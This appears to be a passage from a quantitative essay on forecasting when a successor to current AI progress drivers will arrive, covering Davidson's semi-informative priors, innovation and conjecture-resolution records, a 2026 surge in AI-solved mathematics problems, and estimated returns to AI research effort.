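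By the end of 2020 there had been 64 years without success, so Laplace's rule gave a 1/66 chance of success in the next year and a 20% chance by the end of 2036. But the same rule would have given the Dartmouth researchers a 50% chance of success in their first year and 91% in their first ten. With months as trials, the ten-year figure rises to 99%. Ambitious research programmes rarely succeed that fast, and an arbitrary choice between months and years shouldn't change the answer.

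Laplace's rule ignores everything except the record of failures. Davidson's shorter summary, *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, gives the example of a building that has stood for a month. People would expect it to last longer than another month, because most buildings stand for years. The rule works much better once something has outlasted people's original expectations, because its age is then the best evidence available. By this argument, Lindy's law is less reliable for reasoning models, which are two years old, than for the transformer.

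### Davidson's four inputs

Davidson kept the repeated trials but replaced Laplace's uniform prior with a more flexible one, a beta distribution. If the first trial has a chance of 1/N, then after n failures the chance that the next trial succeeds is

1 / (N + n/v)

where v is a number that controls how fast failures lower the estimate. Laplace's rule is the special case in which N is 2 and v is 1. The start date and the definition of a trial determine n, which makes four inputs in all.

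The first-trial probability, 1/N, represents how hard AGI looked before anyone tried to build it. With v at 1, it implies a 50% chance of success within the first N − 1 trials. Davidson chose it by comparing AGI with several groups of past achievements, giving the most weight to ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build. Davidson listed 11 that succeeded, with a median completion time of 75 years. After an adjustment for having picked successes, this suggested a 25% chance of success within a century, or a first-trial probability of about 1/300. Technologies that transformed work and society are rarer, and give an upper limit of about 1/130 if only the Neolithic and Industrial revolutions count. Davidson considered all of these arguments fairly weak and settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as the central value.

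Davidson calls v the number of virtual successes, because the prior works like a set of imaginary earlier trials, of which v succeeded. Suppose the first-trial probability is 1/100 and 100 trials have failed. With one virtual success, the chance that the next trial succeeds falls to 1/200. With ten, it falls only to 1/110, and with a tenth of a success, it falls to 1/1,100. Davidson thought the update was too small with ten virtual successes and too large with a tenth of one, and preferred values of v between 0.5 and 1.

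The start date determines how many years of failure count. Davidson mostly used 1956, but also tried 2000, when computing power comparable to a human brain's first became affordable to a large project. The later date raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from 8.9% to 12% if the first-trial probability is 1/100. At 1/1000 the change makes almost no difference, because a forecaster who expected AGI to take many centuries learns little from 64 years of failure.

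The last input is the definition of a trial, for which Davidson used calendar years, 1% rises in total researcher-years so far, and 1% rises in the computation used for the largest AI system. To keep these comparable, Davidson assumed that a field growing at 4.3% a year, the long-run average for US research, completes one calendar year's worth of trials each year. The number of AI papers had been growing at about 11% a year, so AI was completing roughly two and a half times as many.

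| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| 1% rise in total researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| 1% rise in the largest training computation | 2% | 15% | 22% |

The table gives Davidson's estimates of the chance of AGI by the end of 2036. Counting researcher-years makes the trials come two and a half times as fast, but it only doubles the central estimate because it also adds more failures since 1956.

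Davidson combined the three definitions, gave some weight to AGI being impossible, and estimated an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a range of 1% to 18%, and a 20% chance by 2100. Davidson also calculated that the 8% would fall to 4.6% if AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025. These figures are now mainly of historical interest because they deliberately leave out what AI systems can do, the evidence that has changed most since 2021.

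The event was also AGI, which had never happened, so Davidson had to take the first-trial probability from other fields. New drivers have arrived several times, so a forecaster can use the gaps between them instead. Suppose someone in 2024 expected reasoning training to have a median life of three years, about the average gap in the five-event record. With one virtual success, that means a first-trial probability of 1/4. After two years without a successor, the chance of one in the next three years is then 38%, well below the 60% from Lindy's law. A forecaster who trusted the earlier gaps more might use five virtual successes, which gives 52%, close to the five-event forecast. Adding a reasonable prior therefore removes much of the disagreement.

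### Counting effort instead of years

Replacing years with effort can change a forecast much more than adjusting the prior does. When a trial is a 1% rise in total effort, the number of trials between an earlier total K₁ and a later total K₂ is

ln(K₂/K₁) / ln(1.01)

so the clock runs on the logarithm of cumulative effort. Going from 100 to 200 researcher-years takes as many trials as going from 100,000 to 200,000.

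Davidson derived this from a standard equation for research progress, in which each 1% rise in cumulative effort improves the technology by a fixed percentage, and from the assumption that each such improvement is equally likely to be the one that produces AGI. The search models from economics give the same result, because they make the hazard proportional to E/K, which is the growth rate of K.

If total effort grows by a constant percentage each year, its logarithm rises by the same amount every year. Measuring time by this logarithm is then equivalent to measuring it in years, so Lindy's law still gives a median wait of nine years for a successor to the transformer.

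The result is very different if each researcher-year is a trial, so that the clock runs on total effort itself. Gott's argument then starts from a random researcher-year instead of a random moment. In a growing field most research happens late in a driver's life, so a random researcher-year is probably close to the end. The chance of no successor becomes K₀/K, where K₀ is total effort today and K is total effort at the later date, and the median wait is the time effort takes to double. At 50% growth a year, that is

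ln 2 / ln 1.5 ≈ 1.7 years

The 50% figure is only an illustration. At the growth rates in the dated record, the number of AI papers doubles in about five years, and training computation doubles in less than six months.

The table shows the median wait for a successor to the transformer under each clock, assuming that total effort has grown 50% a year since 2017 and will either keep growing at that rate or rise each year by only the same amount as it does now.

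| Clock | Growth continues | Yearly effort stays at today's level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Calendar years | 9 years | 9 years |
| Logarithm of total effort | 9 years | 92 years |
| Total effort | 1.7 years | 2.5 years |

The median wait is long because effort has grown so quickly. Total effort has increased about 38-fold since 2017 without producing a successor, so on the logarithmic clock there is an even chance that one arrives before total effort grows another 38-fold. At a constant yearly effort, that growth would take 92 years.

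Alexander's "upper bound" therefore holds only under some assumptions. If every researcher-year has the same chance of success, growth in research makes the wait much shorter than Lindy's law predicts. On the logarithmic clock, steady growth keeps the median at nine years. Only faster growth would shorten it, and a slowdown could make it far longer.

Davidson rejected the clock that counts each researcher-year equally. As long as effort grows exponentially, this clock implies a constant hazard, 0.41 a year in this example. After 1,000 years of growing effort without AGI, the forecaster would still give it the same chance of arriving in the next year. Davidson also pointed out that the clock concentrates the probability of AGI's arrival in a few decades, which is hard to justify for someone who doesn't know how difficult the problem is.

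The transformer's history is also evidence against this clock. If every doubling of the field's total effort had a 50% chance of producing something equally revolutionary, the chance of no such advance in nine years would be only 2.6%, assuming total effort grew 50% a year. Davidson recommends giving each plausible rule some initial weight, then shifting weight towards the rules that better predicted the record. If a forecaster initially split the weight equally between this clock and a rule that gave a 50% chance of no such advance in those nine years, the clock's weight would now be about 5%.

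For new drivers of any size, however, the same hazard of 0.41 a year fits well. It implies about 6.5 transitions in 16 years, and the illustrative record has five. A median wait of 1.7 years is therefore implausible for another advance on the scale of the transformer, but reasonable for one on the scale of RLHF or reasoning training.

### Objections to the trials themselves

A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Grokking semi informative priors over AI timelines* rejects the whole approach, arguing that a "first trial" isn't clear-cut and has no sensible probability, so the resulting prior is useless. Davidson answers that the trials are only a convenient way to build a distribution over the total time or effort needed. A forecaster can set the first-trial probability from an estimate of the chance of success within 20 or 100 years, and then it hardly matters whether a trial lasts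 a month or a year.

This deals with the definition of a trial but leaves the first-trial probability to judgement. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), a review of the framework, concludes that the choice of comparison groups greatly affects the result. Davidson likewise considers the first-trial probability both the most important input and the hardest to estimate. Raising it from 1/1000 to 1/100 increases the calendar-year estimate for 2036 from 1.5% to 8.9%.

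Another objection is that research isn't a series of independent attempts, each with the same chance of success. AGI might require several breakthroughs, in which case success in the first few years was practically impossible. Davidson tested models in which researchers must complete several steps, in parallel or one after another. In these models, the yearly chance of success starts very low, rises for some decades and then slowly declines. After about 50 years it is within a factor of two of the simpler model's, if both models give the same chance of success in the first century and the forecaster doesn't know how many steps remain.

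That reply works less well for new drivers, because the relevant periods are much shorter. New methods have taken years to go from publication to dominance, so a new driver is unlikely to be replaced within months unless its successor was already in development when it arrived. But under Lindy's law the hazard is highest when the driver is youngest, at 2 per year after six months and 1 per year after twelve. The 60% forecast for reasoning models comes from this part of the curve, which is another reason to prefer a forecast based on the whole record.

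Davidson also says the framework stops being useful when a forecaster can measure how much of the work is finished or recognise early signs of success. Nobody has a reliable measure of progress towards the next driver, but early signs probably exist, because methods become dominant some time after they are published. If a new driver is going to take over by 2029, researchers may well have published the method already. A forecaster would learn more from knowing which current candidate improves fastest with scale than from knowing the age of the transformer.

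## Counts of major innovations and solved mathematical problems

Five transitions are too few to reveal a trend, but other kinds of discovery have longer records. Economists have listed the major innovations made since the eighteenth century, and mathematicians keep lists of open problems and note when each is solved. These discoveries differ from new drivers of AI progress in ways that affect the comparison, but people had to search for them too, and there are enough of them to show how a hazard changes over decades or centuries.

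### Mensch's depression trigger

Most work on innovation counts began as an argument about the economy. In the 1920s the Russian economist Nikolai Kondratieff described long waves in prices and output, each lasting about half a century. To explain them, Gerhard Mensch claimed in a 1975 book, translated as *Stalemate in Technology*, that basic innovations, the ones that give rise to new industries, cluster towards the end of a long downturn. In good times firms can keep making money from existing technology, so they neglect risky inventions. They develop them once profits have fallen so far that they have no better option. Mensch also showed that inventions occur more randomly over time than innovations, which suggests that firms choose when to bring an invention to market.

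If AI laboratories behaved this way, the hazard of a transition would stay low while the current driver kept producing progress and jump when it stalled. Scott Alexander's view that laboratories won't risk new paradigms while scaling still works implies roughly this pattern.

Mensch's data were weak. Silverberg recounts how Clark, Freeman and Soete criticised Mensch for relying, somewhat arbitrarily, on a 1958 collection whose compilers had never meant it as a representative sample. The collection also covered inventions more than innovations. De Groot and Franses (2005) report in *Cycles in basic innovations* that the same critics found much weaker clustering than Mensch had, mostly at the start of the recovery. The critics also argued that the economy responds when an innovation spreads, which can be many years after its introduction. The same delay makes AI's transitions harder to date.

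Random events also cluster by chance. If innovations arrived as a Poisson process with a constant rate of one a year, 37% of years would have none and 8% would have three or more. Silverberg notes that many writers on clustering didn't realise they should test against a Poisson process. Kleinknecht and Solomou, for example, used tests that assume a normal distribution, which small yearly counts don't have. They also divided the record into periods based on the dates of long waves, and periods chosen this way can be busy or quiet by chance.

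### A slow trend with random clusters

Silverberg and Lehnert addressed both problems in 1993 with tests designed for Poisson data. They found that the arrival rate of basic innovations had grown by between 0.5% and 1% a year, depending on the list. The yearly counts also varied more than a Poisson process would produce, which is called overdispersion. Removing the growth trend greatly reduced the overdispersion, but what remained was still significant.

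A decade later, Silverberg and Verspagen (2003), in *Breaking the waves*, merged two earlier lists of innovations, counting each innovation once and using the earlier date where the lists disagreed. They compared a Poisson model with a negative binomial model, in which the arrival rate varies at random around its trend. The negative binomial model fitted significantly better, so the clusters are real. But they found no sign that the clusters recur at regular intervals, or that one burst of innovation helps cause another. They concluded that writers who attribute long waves to clusters of innovations had "stretched the statistical evidence too far".

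Overdispersion makes a forecast less certain because long gaps and sudden bursts both become more common at the same average rate. Suppose that new drivers arrive at an average of 0.2 a year. In a Poisson process, the chance of at least one within five years is 63%, and the chance of three or more is 8%. If the variance of the yearly counts is instead twice their mean, a ratio chosen for illustration, those chances become 50% and 12.5%.

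In the economic models, a new driver may open a fresh pool of ideas, which makes another transition likely soon after. The innovation counts show no such persistence, so the short gaps between AI's recent transitions are a poor reason to expect another short gap. This evidence is indirect because the lists mix many industries, and a burst in one could easily be hidden by unrelated events in the others.

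Silverberg also describes a model of technological search in which more radical innovations cluster more strongly. This would explain why patent counts look fairly smooth while lists of radical innovations are very uneven. If the same pattern holds in AI, a count of small advances would make the arrival of new drivers look steadier than it is.

### Five cycles from 66 regressions

De Groot and Franses used the same merged list but reached a different conclusion. They analysed the yearly counts from 1764 to 1976 and reported cycles of 5, 13, 24, 34 and 61 years. To find them, they ran 66 regressions, one for each cycle length from 1 to 66 years, then put the five best-fitting lengths into a single Poisson model with a trend.

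Two of the five cycles are not significant even before correcting for the search through 66 cycle lengths. The 13-year cycle has a p-value of 0.11 and the 34-year cycle has one of 0.34. The other three look strong before correction, with p-values of 0.0001 for 61 years, 0.005 for 24 years and 0.008 for 5 years. Multiplying each p-value by 66, a simple and rather strict correction, raises these to 0.007, 0.3 and 0.5.

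One problem with the 61-year cycle is that the record covers only three and a half repetitions. Another is that the model assumes Poisson counts, which makes patterns look more significant than they are when the data are overdispersed, as Silverberg and Verspagen found. The cycle's relation to the economy also reverses partway through. Between 1750 and 1850, innovations were scarcest when the economy was at the bottom of a long wave, while from 1883 they were most common at that point. Mensch's theory predicts only the later pattern. De Groot and Franses leave the reversal to further research and say they can't tell which pattern will hold in future.

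Random arrivals can also produce what looks like a long wave. Silverberg and Lehnert built a model of an economy in which innovations arrive at random, at a constant average rate, and firms gradually invest in them. The simulated economy has large swings over 40 to 60 years, although nothing in the model repeats on that schedule. An AI forecaster therefore has little reason to make the hazard rate cyclical.

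The evidence for the trend is stronger. De Groot and Franses estimate growth of 1.05% a year, with the fitted rate, excluding cycles, rising from about 0.3 basic innovations a year in 1764 to about 2.8 in 1976. That growth is close to the top of Silverberg and Lehnert's range.

### Innovations and research effort

Research effort grew much faster than the rate of basic innovations, at least in the twentieth century. At 1.05% a year, the rate of basic innovations rises only 1.5-fold in 40 years. Kortum started from evidence that US research employment had grown sixfold in four decades, and Tom Davidson used 4.3% a year as the long-run average growth of US research.

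With Davidson's figure of 4.3% annual growth in research effort, the net elasticity, λ − φ, is between 0.12 and 0.25. The estimate from AI's five transitions falls in that range, but it is too imprecise for the agreement to mean much. Davidson's figure also describes a much later period than most of the innovation record. If research effort grew by an average of 2% a year from 1764 to 1976, the elasticity would be between 0.25 and 0.5.

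The lower range is still a rough guide if AI resembles the rest of technology. With AI research effort growing at a continuous rate of 0.3 a year, the hazard of a new driver would rise by about 4% to 8% a year and double in roughly 9 to 19 years. That is slow enough for a constant hazard to be a reasonable approximation over five years.

As with lists of AI breakthroughs, compilers can forget early events, which makes the trend look steeper than it was, or fail to recognise recent ones, which makes it look flatter. If the true rate had grown sixfold in 40 years while the lists show a 1.5-fold rise, compilers would have missed three in four of the later innovations that they would have included had they happened earlier. That could happen in the last few years of a list, but it is hard to believe over four decades.

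A more serious possibility is that the standard for inclusion changes over time. There is no objective test of whether an innovation is basic, and compilers may choose the most important ones of each period. If they choose about the same number for every decade, the list will show a nearly constant rate however fast innovation actually speeds up. The low elasticity would then result from how the lists are compiled and would be weak evidence about whether ideas get harder to find.

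By definition, a method must also contribute more to count as a driver when progress is faster. An advance as large as the transformer might not qualify in a year when AI improved twice as quickly. Some of the apparent steadiness of transitions therefore comes from the definition, and the hazard for new drivers could stay constant while progress accelerates.

### Kurzweil's doubling every decade

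In the 2001 essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil claimed that the rate of paradigm shifts doubles every decade, which is a continuous growth rate of 6.9% a year.

| Series | Growth per year | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Basic innovations, Silverberg and Lehnert | 0.5–1% | 69–139 years |
| Basic innovations, de Groot and Franses | 1.05% | 66 years |
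| US research effort, Davidson's long-run average | 4.3% | 16 years |
| AI transitions since 2010, five-event record | 4.7% (−14% to 25%) | 15 years |
| Paradigm shifts, Kurzweil | 6.9% | 10 years |

Kurzweil's 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, supports the claim with milestones from 15 lists, running from the origin of life to the computer age. A chart plots the time from each milestone to the next against how long ago the milestone happened. On logarithmic axes, the points lie close to a straight line, so the gaps shrink steadily towards the present.

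People who remember recent events in more detail would produce the same line. For example, a list might contain four events, from 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years ago. The gap after each of the first three is 90% of the event's age, so the points form a straight line. The pattern comes entirely from the author's choice of one event for each tenfold step back in time. An author who chose events the same way in 1900 would have found that history was accelerating towards 1900.

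The physicist Theodore Modis, whose collection of milestones Kurzweil had used, raised a different objection in *The Singularity Myth* (2006). Modis argued that natural growth follows S-curves, which look exponential early on, and that milestones come further apart again after the midpoint. This is a reasonable argument against extrapolating the exponential trend, but milestone lists can't show where the midpoint is. Modis's own forecast of a slowdown relies on the same kind of list, so it is subject to the same bias.

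The innovation counts are better evidence because the compilers tried to apply one standard to every period. They are inconsistent with Kurzweil's rate unless that standard rose a great deal over time. AI's own record doesn't distinguish between growth rates of 1% and 6.9%, since its interval includes both. Over short periods the difference is modest. Starting from a hazard of 0.2 a year, Kurzweil's growth rate gives a 70% chance of a transition within five years, compared with 63% if the hazard stays constant.

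### How long conjectures last

Mathematics has a cleaner record than technology because a conjecture has a proposal date and usually a clear date of proof or disproof. *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, by Bergal for the research group AI Impacts, measured how long notable conjectures stay open. The group collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia in 2014 and updated their status in 2020.

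Many of the conjectures were still open, so their waits were censored. Bergal used the Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard method for such data. For each age at which someone resolved a conjecture, the method takes the conjectures that had reached that age unresolved and calculates the fraction that stayed open. Multiplying the fractions up to a given age gives the estimated chance that a conjecture stays open past that age. A conjecture that is still open counts as a survivor up to its current age and then leaves the calculation.

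The resulting curve is close to an exponential with a half-life of 117 years, which implies a constant hazard of ln(2)/117, or about 0.6% a year. A conjecture that had been open for a century was about as likely to be solved in the next year as a new one.

That is surprising, because the number of mathematicians grew enormously over the same period. Far more people could work on a conjecture from 1800 in 1950 than in 1820, so its hazard should have risen. One explanation is that growing effort and growing difficulty roughly cancelled out, as they may have in AI.

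Bergal lists biases in the curve. People may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone solved it, which would make the hazard look too high. Very hard problems may become famous because they are hard, which would make the hazard look too low. The far end of the curve is also unreliable because there are few data points for the oldest conjectures.

Lists that mathematicians drew up in advance avoid some of these biases, because nobody knew which problems would be solved. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) tracks several such lists. The hazards in the table below are based on the assumption that the rate was constant up to the end of 2025.

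| List | Problems | Resolved by end of 2025 | Hazard per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conjectures on Wikipedia, Bergal | Not applicable | Half-life of 117 years | 0.6% |
| Millennium Prize Problems, 2000 | 7 | 1 | 0.6% |
| Smale's problems, 1998 | 18 | 4 | 0.9% |
| Ben Green's open problems, since 2018 | 101 | 13 | 2.0% |

Green's list has the highest hazard, perhaps because it is meant as a working list for active researchers rather than a collection of landmark problems. The first three lists have more similar hazards, but only one Millennium problem has been solved, which is too few to estimate a hazard reliably.

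Dating can be a problem even in mathematics. Paul Erdős left hundreds of questions, which Thomas Bloom has collected on a website. Between the start of 2024 and August 2025, 111 of them went from "open" to "solved", but mathematicians had solved some of these years before (Quanta Magazine, 2026). A forecaster who used the dates of the status changes would see an acceleration that was partly due to better record-keeping.

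### The 2026 wave

As of August 2026, *How much has discovery accelerated?* had found only weak evidence that AI had raised the rate at which problems on such lists were solved. The increase was beyond doubt a few months later, after AI systems, or mathematicians relying heavily on them, had solved dozens of well-known problems. The most famous was the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved on 20 November with the company's internal Claude models.

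*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) gives the best measure of the change. It ranks open problems by how often papers mention them, and 32 of the top 100 were solved in six months. At Bergal's hazard of 0.006 per year, the expected number is 100 × 0.006 × 0.5, or 0.3. Heavily discussed problems may attract more work than the average Wikipedia conjecture in Bergal's set, but even the hazard from Green's list gives an expected number of only 1.

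A comparison within djbinder's own data avoids most of this difficulty. Fewer than 32 such problems were solved in the 34 years from 1992 to 2025, an average of less than one a year, and no single year had more than four. Then 32 of 100 were solved in half a year, so the rate rose at least 70-fold. Solving 32% of the problems in half a year implies a hazard of 0.77 a year, at which half of the remaining problems would be solved within about 11 months.

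That pace may not last, since the first problems solved were presumably the ones best suited to current models. Knowing how often the models fail would help in judging this. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results on ten problems where there had been no progress on the main question for at least a decade. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noticed that the company didn't say how many other problems it had tried without success.

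With its much larger release in October, OpenAI disclosed that it had given an internal model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). It published results on 372 of them, or 9.3%. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of the 372 are full solutions and another 27% settle special cases. Full solutions therefore make up about 6% of the problems posed.

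A success rate of 6% or 9% is lower than ten successes alone would suggest, but it is still extraordinary for the cost. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service. Leech and colleagues very roughly convert that into $100 to $1,000. The successes were also varied. Only 21% of the results are counterexamples, so the model did far more than search for a single case that breaks a rule.

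The other 3,600 or so problems are harder for that model, on average, than the original 4,000, so another attempt with the same model and budget would probably solve a smaller share. The same effect makes the hazard fall with cumulative effort in the economic search models, but here it took only a few weeks. Laboratories would need better models, larger budgets or new problems to keep the rate high.

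### Whether the hazard of a new driver could jump too

A forecast based on all of these lists in 2024 would have put the hazard at around 1% a year and been off by a factor of about 70. The length of the record didn't help, because it covered only human mathematicians. The average of 0.31 AI transitions a year has the same limitation, because people found deep learning, the transformer and reasoning training. If AI systems do most of the searching for the next driver, that average could be far too low.

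Software security shows a similar jump. Developers of the data-transfer tool cURL disclosed 9 vulnerabilities in 2025 and 36 in the first half of 2026, according to *How much has discovery accelerated?*. For OpenSSL, an encryption library, the number rose from 6 in 2025 to 39 by early August 2026, and AI certainly found 18 of those. But many of the extra discoveries were minor, and 12 of the 15 cURL vulnerabilities credited to AI had the lowest severity rating. A count of new drivers includes only very large advances, so more small ones would not raise it. Mathematics is more encouraging because the jump there extended to the most-discussed problems.

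The innovation lists give an example of a new kind of research labour that had no such effect. Joseph Schumpeter observed that the research departments of large companies had taken over most innovation from individual entrepreneurs. Yet no year in the merged list has more than eight basic innovations. Company researchers were still people who worked at roughly the same speed and cost as before, whereas AI can attempt thousands of problems at once.

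A more important difference is that mathematicians had already written the problems down. The website Left to Solve offers 57,410 open problems to anyone with an AI agent, and a proof checker verifies the answers. A researcher looking for the next driver of AI progress has to think of the method first, and no program can confirm that it will become the main source of progress. Even a correct and original result may not become one. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Aaronson knew of no direct practical implications of the October results, though he expected that people who understood the ideas would eventually find some.

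Testing a candidate driver is also slow and expensive. Some methods show their advantage only in large training runs, which cost far more than a few hours of ChatGPT Pro. If AI raised the rate of discovering potential drivers a hundredfold, from 0.3 to 30 a year, the average wait for a discovery would fall from over three years to 12 days. But most of the wait for a transition would remain unless AI also shortened the years between a driver's publication and its dominance.

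The mathematical wave also drew on a backlog of unsolved problems that mathematicians had accumulated over centuries, so a new kind of solver could work through many at once. Jack Morris has observed that the mechanisms behind recent AI breakthroughs date from the 1990s or earlier, which suggests that AI may have a similar stock of promising ideas that researchers published but never tested at scale. But only a few methods can account for most of AI's progress at any one time, so even a large stock could not produce dozens of transitions in six months.

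Checkable answers don't explain the whole difference. *How much has discovery accelerated?* also examined seven measures of algorithmic efficiency, including the speed of training a small language model and the strength of the chess program Stockfish. Each has a clear score that a computer can calculate. These measures are closer to AI research than theorems are, but none showed a clear acceleration by August 2026, and the five improvements to language-model training credited to AI made up a fairly small share of the total.

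It is also several months old and covers only public results. Mathematics looked only modestly faster in the same August comparison, just before its hazard jumped. Laboratories may have kept efficiency improvements private, or people may have spent less money applying AI to these problems than to security flaws. The comparison is consistent with either explanation.

How far the mathematical record applies may depend on which driver comes next. Continual learning is fairly easy to state as a problem, since a laboratory can measure whether a model gets better at a job over several weeks without forgetting its other skills. AI systems could test many solutions this way, at least on small models. The jump in mathematics is a much weaker guide to the arrival of a driver that nobody has yet described, because AI systems would have no defined problem to work on.

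## Measured returns to research effort

Lists of innovations record discoveries but not the research behind them. Economists who study whether ideas get harder to find measure both, by comparing how fast a technology improves with how many people work on it. They have much more data than five transitions provide, but most of it measures steady improvement, which may respond to effort differently from the arrival of a new driver.

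### Research productivity

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017; final version 2020) defines research productivity as a technology's growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers working on it. The effective number is research spending divided by the wage of a skilled worker, so it includes spending on equipment as well as staff.

Moore's law is a well-known example of falling research productivity. The density of computer chips doubled about every two years, a continuous growth rate of about 35% a year, and the industry kept this up for decades by hiring more and more researchers. NBER's *Bang for the R&D Buck Is in a Long, Steady Decline* (2017) reports that this growth became about 18 times harder to generate, so research productivity fell to about one-eighteenth of its earlier level. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of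 ideas* (2017) gives the decline as 6.8% a year, which halves productivity about every ten years.

For the whole US economy, Bloom and colleagues measure improvement by total factor productivity, the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital do not explain. On this measure, research productivity halved about every 13 years.

One objection is that these figures depend on treating exponential growth as normal. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* points out that after 25 doublings, chips were about 32 million times as dense as in the early 1970s. The next doubling would therefore add about 32 million times as much density as the first did. If it takes 18 times as many researchers, research productivity, measured as density added per researcher, has risen by a factor of nearly two million.

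The two measures suit different questions, and neither is wrong. For a hazard rate, the best unit is one in which every step is equally likely to bring a new driver. Percentage improvements are a reasonable choice for AI because developers usually compare methods by the multiple of computation they save. But this choice assumes that equal percentage improvements are equally likely to bring a new driver, and the data on chips can't test that.

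A more basic problem is that the measured research may not cause the measured growth. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) found "remarkably weak" statistical evidence that the usual measure of US research has much effect on total factor productivity. If the link is that weak, the data can't show how strongly returns diminish. The result also depends on what counts as an idea, since patents per unit of research rose in the panel of US firms used to challenge Kortum's starting point.

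### The returns ratio

Growth economists describe steady improvement with the equation that Li and colleagues applied to AI software:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A can be the quality of any technology. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of quality, E^λ × A^(−β). One percent more effort raises this growth rate by λ percent, and one percent higher quality lowers it by β percent.

If quality grows at a steady rate g_A while effort grows at g_E, the two effects must cancel, so λ × g_E = β × g_A. Rearranging gives the returns ratio:

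r = λ/β = g_A/g_E

The returns to research effort, r, measure how many times quality eventually doubles for each doubling of effort. For chips, density grew 35% a year while effort grew 6.8% a year, so r is about 5. If λ is 1, β is 0.2.

The economy as a whole has much lower returns. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) reports that a re-estimate for 1930 to 2015 lowered β from 3.1 to 2.4. With a λ of 3/4, the new β gives an r of 0.31. The older β with a λ of 1 gives 0.32, so r is almost unchanged.

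Ideas for raising chip density and productivity both got harder to find, but doubling research effort produced five doublings of chip density and only a third of a doubling of productivity. We can therefore infer little about the returns to extra research from ideas getting harder to find.

The ratio matters especially for AI because better AI software can itself do research. If AI systems did all the research, an r above 1 would meet the condition for an explosion in Li and colleagues' model. If r were below 1, each round of improvement would contribute less to the next, and the acceleration would fade.

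### Estimates for AI software

Alan Chan and colleagues consider this feedback in GovAI's working paper *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (2026). Li and colleagues took a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01 from that paper, and these central estimates give an r of 1.39. One 90% interval for r runs from 0.73 to 2.09. If the uncertainty is roughly bell-shaped, r has about a one-in-six chance of being below 1.

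Chan and colleagues build on estimates from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, which Ho and Whitfill (2025) wrote for Epoch AI. They define software quality by how much computation a model needs to reach a given level of performance. If this year's models need a third as much as last year's, quality has tripled.

The first method uses the number of published papers as a proxy for research effort. It gives central estimates of r above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, with wide uncertainty. But a count of language model papers omits work in other fields that language models depend on. For example, the transformer's residual connections, which are shortcuts that let information skip layers, drew heavily on computer vision research.

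Ho and Whitfill's second method uses OpenAI's own inputs since late 2022. Spending on computing grew at a continuous rate of about 1.3 a year and staff at 0.85. To combine them, they assume that each input's influence on research equals its share of the cost. OpenAI spent $1 billion on research computing and $700 million on salaries in 2024, which gives computing a share of 59%. Counting only research staff, and including their equity, raises it to about 75%. The average of the two is 67%, and software quality grew at about 1.1 a year, so

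r ≈ 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

The cost share hardly affects this result: r stays between 0.93 and 0.99 whether the share is 59% or 75%. The growth rate of software quality matters far more. Using 1.5 instead of 1.1 would raise r to 1.3. Ho and Whitfill have only an average for this rate and assume it was constant, but they think reasoning models may have raised it.

OpenAI also benefits from academic research, where staff and computing have probably grown more slowly. Including that research would lower the estimated growth of effort and raise r. But the calculation above may also overestimate r. Erdil and colleagues estimated an r of 0.825 for computer chess, using detailed ratings of chess programs over many years. They found that dividing one growth rate by another, as the calculation above does, probably overestimates the returns in chess by a large amount.

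| Technology | r |
| --- | --- |
| US economy, 1930–2015 | 0.31 |
| Computer chess | 0.83 |
| Language models, from OpenAI's staff and computing | 0.96 |
| AI software, central estimate of Chan and colleagues | 1.39 |
| Density of computer chips | about 5 |

*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses another common figure, 1.25, from Erdil and colleagues' work on several kinds of software. All of the software estimates are close enough to 1 that a modest change in the data would move them to the other side of 1.

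The separate values of λ and β are even less certain than their ratio. A λ of 1.40 means doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, although duplicated work should push λ below 1. Ho and Whitfill call values above 1 unrealistic and explain that the data can't identify each exponent separately, though they hope the ratio is still usable. The exponents are hard to separate because effort and software quality have grown together, which is the same collinearity that affects AI's transitions.

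### Experimental compute as a bottleneck

These estimates come from a period when laboratories added researchers and computing power together. AI systems could increase the number of researchers much faster than companies can build data centres, and researchers without computing power can't run many experiments.

Ho and Whitfill's cost shares imply a simple formula for effective effort:

E = C^(2/3) × L^(1/3)

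where C is experimental compute and L is research labour. If C stays fixed, ten times as much labour raises effective effort only 2.15-fold. The returns ratio for automated research is then a third of the usual r, which lowers the central estimate of Chan and colleagues from 1.39 to 0.46. Even the top of the 90% interval, 2.09, becomes 0.70.

The same correction weakens the effect of automated research on the hazard. In an earlier example, a tenfold increase in effort raised the chance of a transition within a year to 51%, with both exponents in the hazard formula set to 1. If only labour rises tenfold and compute stays fixed, the chance is 25%, compared with 18% if effort had kept growing at its previous rate.

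That formula never sets an absolute limit, because enough extra labour can always make up for missing compute. A stricter version is

E = (½ × C^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where a negative ρ means that each input eventually limits the other. With C and L both at 1 today and ρ at −0.2, an infinite amount of labour would raise effort to 2⁵, or 32. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives a similar figure of about 30. With ρ at −1, the maximum would be only 2.

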